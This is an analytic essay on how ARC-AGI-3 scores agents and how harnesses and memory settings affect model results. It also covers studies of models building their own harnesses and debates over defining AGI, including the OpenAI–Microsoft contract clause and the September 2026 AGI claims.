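The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. For each level that the system completes, let *a* be its number of actions and *h* the number taken by the median person who completed that level. The level score is:

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

If people needed 10 actions to complete a level and the system also needed 10, the system scores 100% for that level. If it needed 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%, and if it needed 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio sharply lowers the score for wasted actions, so a system can't do well by trying everything. In official tests, the foundation also stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so it would stop the system that needed 100 actions at 50, and that system would score nothing for the level.

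The cap of 1.15 limits how much an unusually quick solution to one level can make up for a weak score on another. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a level score of about 1.32, but ARC Prize's current scoring page gives 1.15 as the maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the foundation introduced this cap on April 14, 2026. On the same day, the foundation changed the human standard from the second-best player to the median one. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

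Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. Suppose the human number is 10 actions on every level, and a system takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%. The total score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. Between moves, a system can think for any length of time and run any code available to it without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is one part of Chollet's formal measure of intelligence. It doesn't measure how much the system already knew, so the foundation relies on keeping most of the games secret and on a rule about how developers may prepare.

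### The rule against special harnesses

The foundation wants its official ranking to exclude preparation for particular public games and preparation for games of this type in general, such as training a system on thousands of imitations or writing a harness full of useful strategies. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, the foundation published a harness that gets 100% on every one of them by replaying human players' moves. It therefore never reports results from these games in the official ranking.

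The foundation bases this rule on Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalization. A general-purpose model that nobody has adapted to the test is in much the same position as a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. The foundation says it doesn't want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a special system.

The foundation also has some experimental evidence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive and play such games if it had the right strategy, and that success with a special harness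 doesn't carry over to games its designers haven't seen.

The first conclusion is sound, but these two results are not enough to support the second. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked on, so the jump to 97.1% shows a harness helping with an unseen game. BP35 may just be hard, since most people failed it too. The results show that the same harness can greatly raise the score on one game and make no difference on another, so a high score with a special harness is a poor guide to how the model would do elsewhere.

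Later harnesses helped across almost the whole public set. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Two Anthropic models together reached 99% this way with unchanged weights. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second also tried it, and the better score counted. The harness contains a method for studying any game and no facts about particular games, but people chose that method knowing what the test was like, and the official ranking excludes the harness.

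The annual competition allows this kind of preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard while running an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. It records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, and it saves scripts to reuse. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so everything the agent learned about them was in its input and files. The agent adapted during play, but only after Frieder had compressed the model, designed its note-taking and made many other choices for this competition.

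### Is a model's memory part of the system?

A harder dispute concerns software that developers didn't make for the test. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the text the model writes for itself before answering, after each move. The harness kept a record of moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest part once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model therefore had to work out each game from scratch at every move.

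In July 2026 OpenAI repeated the test on the public games with two settings turned on. One keeps the private reasoning available, and the other, called compaction, summarises older material instead of deleting it. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI argues that these settings are a normal part of its products. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and both ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex keep that reasoning. On this view, the official harness tested an impaired version of the system. The foundation chose a minimal harness to expose models' weaknesses and compare all companies' models under the same conditions.

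Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allowed general settings but still ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. The settings had to be available to all of a company's customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

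The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's own company designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, both on games that are not public. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. The memory features thus affected its score far more than how long it reasoned about each move.

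The table gives each model's best reported score. The figures for the three newest models come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

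The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. With that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Scores on public and secret games are also hard to compare. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the others, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the games it uses for commercial models.

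The adapter seems to be part of the system rather than developer help. Its memory features, retained reasoning and compaction, contain no part of the solution to any game, and OpenAI had already built them for ordinary work. A person who had to forget their reasoning after every move and rely on brief notes would also play worse, and nobody would call an ordinary memory outside help.

However, OpenAI found the problem by examining its model's failed attempts after a low score, which is the sort of work the test is supposed to make unnecessary. The company fixed it by turning on features that ChatGPT's users already had, so it added nothing new, but someone still had to diagnose the problem. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model, although it grants that any paying programmer can use the same features. The foundation believes that a future AGI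 should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

The adapter score is more useful for judging whether a deployed product needs its developers when a new game arrives, because the adapter resembles the product, while the standard score is better for comparing how well models manage a small memory by themselves. This distinction may not last, since the foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside companies' models. For example, people first got models to reason step by step by asking them to, and OpenAI later built such reasoning into its model o1.

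Neither score shows how the companies trained their models. The test had been public for more than five months when Astra appeared, long enough for a company to train on imitations of the games. But skill at the foundation's earlier puzzle test doesn't guarantee success on this one. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

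The scores also leave out the cost of running the model. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted. But the test measures efficiency by the number of actions, and in a run at its highest reasoning effort with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

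### Models that build their own harnesses

When the foundation let Astra run code in a separate trial, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting where patrols would go. Harness engineers usually do such work. If a model could do all of it reliably, a system could improve its own harness without human developers. (Whether an AI that rewrites a system's code is itself a developer depends on where one draws the system's boundary.)

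Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models can do this with seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made nine combinations. Each model went through the same procedure:

1. **Build.** The model received documentation and a nearly empty folder, and wrote a complete harness for playing ARC-AGI-3 games. It worked through OpenCode, a general programming tool that stayed the same throughout.
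2. **Check.** An automatic check confirmed that the harness could run and make moves in two games. If it couldn't, the model saw the error records and had up to ten chances to repair it.
3. **Play.** The same model used its harness to play five development games.
4. **Revise.** The model received its own code along with recordings of play, scores and costs. It could change anything or leave the harness alone. It then played the five games again and revised a second time.
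5. **Test.** The original harness and both revisions played the five development games and twenty held-out games. The model had received no feedback from the held-out games.

Lehmann and Vahdati had each combination build three harnesses independently. This gave 27 lineages, each with an original harness and its two revisions. No person edited the code or gave advice.

All 27 lineages began with a working harness, but the quality ranged from useless to nearly perfect. The table shows average scores on the held-out games.

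| Model and reasoning effort | Original harness | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 83 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0 | 0 |

Across all 27 lineages, the two revisions raised the average held-out score by only 2.80 points, from 24.54 to 27.34. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the result is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a useful gain. Fifteen lineages improved and twelve got worse. Some of these changes are probably due to luck, because scores varied by about four points when Lehmann and Vahdati tested one unchanged harness ten times. With 27 lineages, they could reliably detect an average change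 only if it was about 6.5 points or more.

The models improved much more on the five games they had studied. Lehmann and Vahdati define the harness adaptation gap as the gain on development games minus the gain on held-out games:

*G* = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62

The confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.78 to 9.77, so the gap is better established than the held-out gain. The two groups of games had similar scores before the revisions, 26.13 and 24.54, so the held-out games weren't much harder. The gap more likely arose because the models fitted their harnesses to the games they had seen. Xu and Ren warned that human developers do the same when they debug a system on familiar problems.

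Results varied widely between lineages. In one, Sol detected that its harness was hitting a limit on decisions and using its memory poorly. Sol's second revision changed both, and the held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 at almost the same cost. In another, Sol replaced a long chain of connected reasoning with separate calls and a short memory. This cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Across the study, 18 of the 27 final harnesses were cheaper to run than the originals, but half of those 18 also scored lower.

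Models were free to keep a harness that already worked, but none did. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if each lineage had used the version that scored best on the development games. The average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and five lineages would have got worse instead of twelve. Nine would have kept their original harness. Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new trial, but it uses only scores that the models already had.

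Building a working harness and reliably improving it are therefore separate abilities. A model can write a good harness, read the records of its failures and make a sensible change, yet fail to determine whether the change improved the harness. Human engineers keep the old version and compare it with the new one, and a system meant to work without developers would have to do the same.

People still design better harnesses for some of these models. Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati had earlier developed with a colleague, scored 100 on every public game with Opus 5 at extra high effort, while the harnesses that the model built for itself averaged 39.95 on the twenty held-out ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing their final design, and Tycho appears to call the model hundreds of times per game. Opus 5's harnesses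 called it only 14 to 18 times and left most decisions to fixed code, perhaps partly because the model was prompted to be economical.

The choice of harness matters less for Astra, the strongest model. It scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with its own harnesses after two revisions, somewhat below the 99.9 it scored on other games with OpenAI's general memory features.

The study covers one kind of task and only two rounds of revision, and longer runs might produce better or worse results. The games were public, so they may have appeared in some models' training data. People also set up the procedure, chose the development games and supplied the feedback, so the result is evidence about how well models revise their harnesses within a human-designed process.

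### Revising for one game or for many

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found both a failure and a clear success in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They first used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. They let models revise a harness on 45 of the tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

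Wang and colleagues suspect that earlier reports of improvement came partly from giving models extra attempts. When a model could check its work against the tasks' own tests, the average success rate was 82.0% if it made five separate attempts and kept one that passed, and 69.7% if the harness was revised over five rounds. Anyone who claims that a system has improved its own software should therefore compare it with a system that put the same effort into trying again.

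On ARC-AGI-3, the aim was to have a model revise its harness while playing a game, for that game alone, rather than to find one harness that would work on new games. The model could write itself notes, instructions and tools, such as a program that compares two successive screens. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 on the public games with this method, compared with 43.3 when it could revise only its way of playing. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2, compared with 21.1. Both methods had the same budget of 2,000 actions.

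Most of the benefit for Terra came from tools and instructions. Letting it revise only its notes raised the average to 25.9. When it could revise the whole harness, its score on TR87 rose from 11.8 to 100. The changes didn't always help, and on one game Opus 4.8's score fell from 18.5 to 3.6.

These results are consistent with those of Lehmann and Vahdati. Models can use what they learn from a game to improve at that game, but they have more trouble turning it into software that helps with the next one. The agents' written lessons at the simulated bank showed a similar pattern.

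Success within one game matters for a definition based on developer intervention, because a model that writes its own tools on the spot can cope with a new problem without calling its developers. But a system that can't carry improvements forward has to start again with each problem, and if its general methods turn out to be inadequate, its developers will probably have to improve them. Wang and colleagues' models also had a good start, because people had designed the harness they revised.

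### Small games and the open world

Astra is arguably a general system, at least for games like the 55 it played, because developers no longer have to help with each new game. It played all 55 without instructions, using one set of weights and one harness, and nobody had to prepare a new solver for any of them. DeepMind's developers, by contrast, needed a separate network for each of 49 Atari games. Six months before Astra's result, the best models had failed almost completely in this area.

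The foundation nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This fits the foundation's own definition, which covers every skill a human can acquire. Learning to play small puzzle games quickly is only one skill, or at most a narrow family of skills.

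The games are also closed in ways that most work isn't. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The grid doesn't change until the player acts, so the player faces none of the time pressure that Wang's definition of intelligence requires. The designers made sure a person could finish each game in about twenty minutes, using only what the game shows and the most basic knowledge of objects and space. Later levels add new rules, but these rules build on the earlier ones.

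A set of unfamiliar but solvable games tests whether a system can work out new rules from a little experience, which is part of what it needs in an open environment. The games don't test whether it notices that rules it learned months ago have stopped applying. For example, when a shop starts selling in Portugal, its email sorter takes on work that, unlike a game, has no set end. The sorter may get no clear signal that it has filed a message correctly, the staff may disagree about where the message belongs, and the right answer may change when a supplier goes out of business.

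The foundation also scores each game separately, so a system can get 100% without retaining anything it learned from one game to the next. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Those tasks would be a harder kind of problem, but a system that can invent an idea in an afternoon could still need its developers' help to stay useful for a year.

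## Can researchers agree on a minimal definition?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president was willing to call Astra an AGI, but the foundation whose games it had mastered was not. Both knew Astra's scores but disagreed about what "AGI" means. A minimal definition, containing only the conditions that nearly all researchers accept, might settle such disagreements.

### What a minimal consensus could be

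A minimal consensus could take any of three forms. Researchers might agree on conditions that every AGI must meet, which would let them all rule out a chess program. They might agree on a test so demanding that they would all accept any system that passed it as AGI. Or they might agree on the core of a definition and leave some parts for each researcher to fill in.

If researchers define AGI precisely, they already share some necessary conditions and a sufficient test. Suppose Ana calls a system an AGI if it can do most jobs, and Ben does so if it keeps learning from experience. Both must accept that an AGI does most jobs *or* keeps learning, because a system that did neither would satisfy neither of them. Both would also accept any system that did most jobs *and* kept learning. More generally, let *D*<sub>1</sub>, …, *D*<sub>n</sub> be all the definitions in use:

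- "*D*<sub>1</sub> or *D*<sub>2</sub> or … or *D*<sub>n</sub>" is the strictest condition that everyone accepts as necessary.
- "*D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> and … and *D*<sub>n</sub>" is the easiest test that everyone accepts as sufficient.

Agreement on the clear cases is of little use if many systems fall between them. Ana and Ben will still argue about a system that does most jobs but never learns. Each new definition widens the disputed range or leaves it the same.

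Xu tries to find a core definition that researchers can share. He lists five common views of intelligence: that it emerges from the brain, appears in sophisticated behaviour, is the ability to solve problems, is a sum of mental functions, or is the ability to adapt. He considers them all broadly correct, but thinks researchers disagree much less about learning than about the rest. So he puts adaptation, limited resources and an open environment in the core, and leaves disputed matters to his open set of principles.

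Xu also writes that the meaning of AGI will not be completely clear until almost all researchers accept an actual system as an AGI. Even then, they might disagree about what made it one.

### Do capability definitions share Xu's core?

Some definitions of AGI include learning. Xu quotes a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The paper defined AGI by broad capabilities at or above human level, including reasoning, planning and "the ability to learn from experience". The frameworks of Morris and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues also include learning.

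But an expert system that never learned after deployment could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, and Xu's core would exclude it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept learning that disappears when a conversation ends, but Xu's core doesn't specify whether such temporary learning is enough. Legg and Hutter reject Xu's condition of limited resources.

The core also lacks a standard of performance, the most important part of capability definitions. Xu thinks that because Morris and colleagues ignore mechanisms, they in effect leave his set of principles empty. But with no principles, a computer that improved very slowly in a changing shop would be an AGI. Morris and colleagues would rate it Emerging at best, and it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues could fill the empty set with a performance standard, if Xu allowed that to count as a principle. This would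 make the definition stricter, so it would still exclude the expert system that the core already excludes.

Even researchers who define intelligence by adaptation have met objections to making it the core. Crosby and Shevlin, for example, want success at tasks to count for more in Wang's definition. Xu's core therefore summarizes well what one group of researchers believes, but it doesn't cover several influential definitions based on capability.

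### What researchers say when asked

The organisers of the 2006 AGI workshop declined to choose a definition. They wrote in the proceedings, as quoted by Xu, that it was "too early to conclude with any scientific definiteness" which conception of intelligence was correct. Xu thought that, after 18 years, researchers had waited long enough to settle on a definition.

Wang was less hopeful in 2019. He wrote that the existing working definitions of AI each had some value but were not equivalent, and were even incompatible. To show that there was no widely accepted definition, he cited works including a 2018 paper by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, who had surveyed researchers about definitions of intelligence. Xu calls Wang's own definition "well-accepted" but adds that many people object to it.

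*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey, found considerable agreement about what matters for intelligence. Between November 2024 and January 2025, it collected complete answers from 303 researchers in fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, who chose which of ten criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". The table shows seven of the ten.

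| Criterion | Meaning given in the survey | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or handling new tasks | 83% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Learning or gaining knowledge and skills | 79% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% |
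| Goal achievement | Accomplishing set objectives | 55% |
| Embodiment | Being in a physical environment | 23% |

The high figures for adaptability and knowledge acquisition don't necessarily support Xu's learning axiom, because the survey asked only which criteria were *relevant* to intelligence. Someone can consider learning relevant and still think that a person who can't form new memories is intelligent. The survey's definition of adaptability is also broader than Xu's. A system that handled a new task well on the first attempt, using only what it already knew, would meet the survey's definition without improving.

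Agreement on each criterion also doesn't guarantee agreement on all of them together. If the 14% of respondents who left out generalization, the 17% who left out adaptability and the 17% who left out reasoning were all different people, only 52% would have chosen all three. The true figure is probably higher, because people who chose generalization also tended to choose adaptability.

Researchers who shared the criteria still applied them differently. Students, postdocs and senior researchers chose much the same criteria, apart from small differences over embodiment and interaction with the environment. But about 56% of students considered the language models of the time intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not. 62% of all respondents thought no existing test measured intelligence adequately.

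Højer and colleagues asked about intelligence, not AGI. They note that surveys about when AGI will arrive don't focus on definitions, so nobody seems to have measured how far researchers agree on what "AGI" means. Their respondents were mostly academics, and only 16% listed creating intelligent technology among their research goals, so people who build AI for a living might answer differently. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested in the subject find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence.

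A smaller group has agreed on much more. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has 33 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who warns of AI's dangers, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for language models, which suggests that people with very different expectations of AI can agree on how to measure it. Their high standard may have helped, because someone who doubts that current models are generally intelligent risks little by accepting a test that requires a score of 100% in ten domains.

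### Would a shared definition be desirable?

Some researchers don't want the field to unite around AGI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that the idea of AGI makes it harder to choose good goals. They describe six traps, including the "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word hides disagreement about what people are trying to build, and "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. The paper also lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and whether the tasks were available in training.

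The other four traps concern bad science, hidden values, goals chosen through luck or commercial incentives, and the exclusion of people whom AI affects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They say strong agreement on a goal may be crucial in a case like climate change, but they think researchers shouldn't start by assuming that they need a common goal.

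They consider the objection that better definitions would avoid the traps. They credit Morris and colleagues with openly examining disagreements about AGI, and accept that such work may help. But they answer that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word now has so much cultural significance that even careful definitions will feed exaggerated claims.

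This is a stronger argument against making AGI the goal of a field than against defining it. People can define inflation without wanting more of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want researchers to help the public distinguish hype from reality, and checking a company's claim to have built an AGI requires some idea of what would make the claim true.

The warning about false consensus applies to Xu's approach. Two researchers could both accept his core definition while one fills the part it leaves open with emotion and planning and the other leaves it empty. They would then use the same term for very different machines, and might not notice until someone built one. The definition avoids this problem only if researchers say what they have put in the open part.

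Many researchers seem to share the doubts about AGI as a goal. In a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of respondents preferred to prioritize AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI", according to a Tech Policy Press article by one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors. However, a researcher could hold that view and still think AGI is easy to define.

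*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a deeper reason to expect disagreement. In it, J. E. Aguilera Briones borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's argument that some concepts are "essentially contested" because they both describe things and praise them. For example, two people may know all the same facts about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art. If "intelligence" is partly a word of praise, more test results won't settle what deserves it. Aguilera Briones adds that Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet, with their respective colleagues, are measuring three different quantities, so better measurements won't make their results converge.

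Disagreement over whether to define AGI by capability or adaptation seems to partly reflect what people want from AI. But people can set a boundary for a particular purpose without agreeing on the concept. Election laws, for example, set a voting age even though people disagree about when a child becomes an adult.

### Is a system general only relative to some tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks. He writes the claim as

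AGI(*A* | 𝒯, *μ*, Π, *B*)

Here *A* is the system and 𝒯 is a family of tasks. *μ* is a probability distribution over them, which determines how often each task comes up. Π measures performance from 0 to 1, and *B* is a budget of computing, memory, time and other resources. To count as an AGI, the system has to satisfy nine conditions, including adaptation within a task, a benefit from earlier tasks, and the ability to pursue goals without "task-specific reprogramming". The simplest condition is breadth:

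Pr<sub>*τ*∼*μ*</sub>[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

The system must reach the standard *θ* on a randomly drawn task *τ* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. If *δ* is 0.1, it may fail at most 10% of tasks.

Suppose the shop's email sorter files every English message correctly and no Portuguese ones. If 5% of messages are in Portuguese, it succeeds 95% of the time and passes. If the Portuguese share rises to 20%, its success rate drops to 80% and it fails, although the sorter hasn't changed. Majumdar concludes that generality is a relation between a system and a set of tasks, and that claims of AGI that don't state a distribution of tasks are undefined, not false.

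Majumdar's proof, however, uses an extreme case. He takes one task that the system does well and another that it does badly, then compares a world containing only the first with a world containing only the second. If the standard is set between the two results, the system passes in the first world and fails in the second. This proves that the verdict can depend on the distribution of tasks, but nobody would call a system general because it succeeded in a world with one task. A definition can exclude such worlds by specifying a broad class of distributions, as he allows. A system that did well at nearly every kind of human work would pass under many mixtures of that work.

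Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can cost a system its AGI status. To show this, he mixes in a task that the system fails:

*μ*′ = (1 − *η*)*μ* + *η* · (the failed task)

Under *μ*′, the system fails at least a share *η* of the time. That guarantees a violation only if *η* is greater than *δ*, so if the system may fail 10% of the time, the proof needs a change of more than 10%. A smaller change is enough if the system already failed some tasks. If it failed 5% of the time, for example, the added task has to make up about 5.3% of the new mixture. Only a system exactly at its limit could lose its status through an arbitrarily small change. The proof of a later theorem, that universal robustness is impossible, has a similar gap because it works only if the system may never fail.

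Majumdar also infers from Rice's theorem that no procedure can certify AGI without error, even if an AGI carries it out on itself. The theorem, a result from computer science, is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It probably does not apply directly, because it covers programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited resources. Even if it does apply, it rules out only a method that is right about every program. Evaluators could still collect good evidence about a particular system, just as engineers test a bridge without a procedure that works for all possible bridges.

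It is still sound advice that anyone who claims a system is general should state the tasks and resources. Chollet had already stated his tasks, and so had Legg and Hutter.

The email example also supports Xu in a way Majumdar doesn't discuss. When the share of Portuguese messages rises, a fixed sorter keeps failing until developers retrain it, while one that learns may recover on its own. If every judgment of generality depends on a distribution, and distributions change, then the ability to recover from a change is a good reason to call a system general. Evaluators could measure how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover without help.

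Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers complaints about vagueness more generally by arguing that a vague destination can still be clear from far away. A driver leaving London for "the north" doesn't need to know where the north begins. For many years this was a good defence of "AGI". No system could do most jobs, learn new ones or hold a sensible conversation, so people with different definitions could agree that AGI was distant and on its rough direction.

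A vague definition of AGI can help people choose a research direction, but it becomes harder to defend as systems get closer to AGI, because people eventually have to decide which systems count. Astra already satisfies Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but would fail one that required lasting changes to its weights. A vague definition is therefore a poor basis for announcing that AGI has been achieved or deciding when a payment should end.

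### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to care about what counted as AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter.

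Fortune (2025) explains that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried it would do so too early. The two companies had opposite interests, since a declaration could free OpenAI from obligations that were valuable to Microsoft. This conflict helps explain the reported threshold of about $100 billion in profits, from a 2023 agreement. According to press reports that Willison quotes, that was the maximum total profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. The companies had apparently based the threshold on what investors were due, which has little to do with intelligence.

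On October 28, 2025, the companies announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, they said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. On April 27, 2026, they announced another agreement, which replaced the remaining references to AGI in the announced terms with fixed dates or removed them (OpenAI, 2026).

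| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's share of revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
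| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Mostly restricted until AGI | Allowed |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

The panel stopped OpenAI from judging its own achievement, but the October announcement didn't say what evidence the experts would need. If the experts had disagreed about whether an AGI must learn, their independence would not have settled the disagreement. The companies then avoided the question by using dates, which both sides can check.

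This doesn't prove that nobody can define AGI. The April agreement was part of a larger bargain in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and stopped paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI. The companies may also have wanted certainty for reasons unrelated to the definition. But they chose to do without a test even though they had more money at stake than any researcher and could have written any test they liked.

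### The announcements of September 2026

Four months later, on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "I think we're there" on AGI, and left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which is much looser than the charter's wording. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, none of the announced terms depended on such a declaration.

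Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) points out that the surrounding sentences were about the Nvidia hardware that had trained Astra and the 400,000 additional processors about to come into use. Nvidia benefits when people believe that more of its chips lead to AGI. That is a reason to want a test chosen by someone else, though it doesn't make Huang's claim false.

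The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for the field, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on September 10. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to converse like a person, to ARC-AGI-3. For some of the older tests, it had results only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other abilities. The society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

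One proposal comes close to a sufficient test. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence that a system was general. Marcus referred to the list in his response to Huang. With such a list, people who expect different results can agree beforehand on what would change their minds. But developers who know the ten tasks can prepare for each one.

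The AGI Society also insists on identifying which system did the work. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. Crediting Astra with the discovery combines the abilities of two systems. The distinction matters for any definition that requires one running system to take on new problems, because a company could otherwise count everything its models had ever done.

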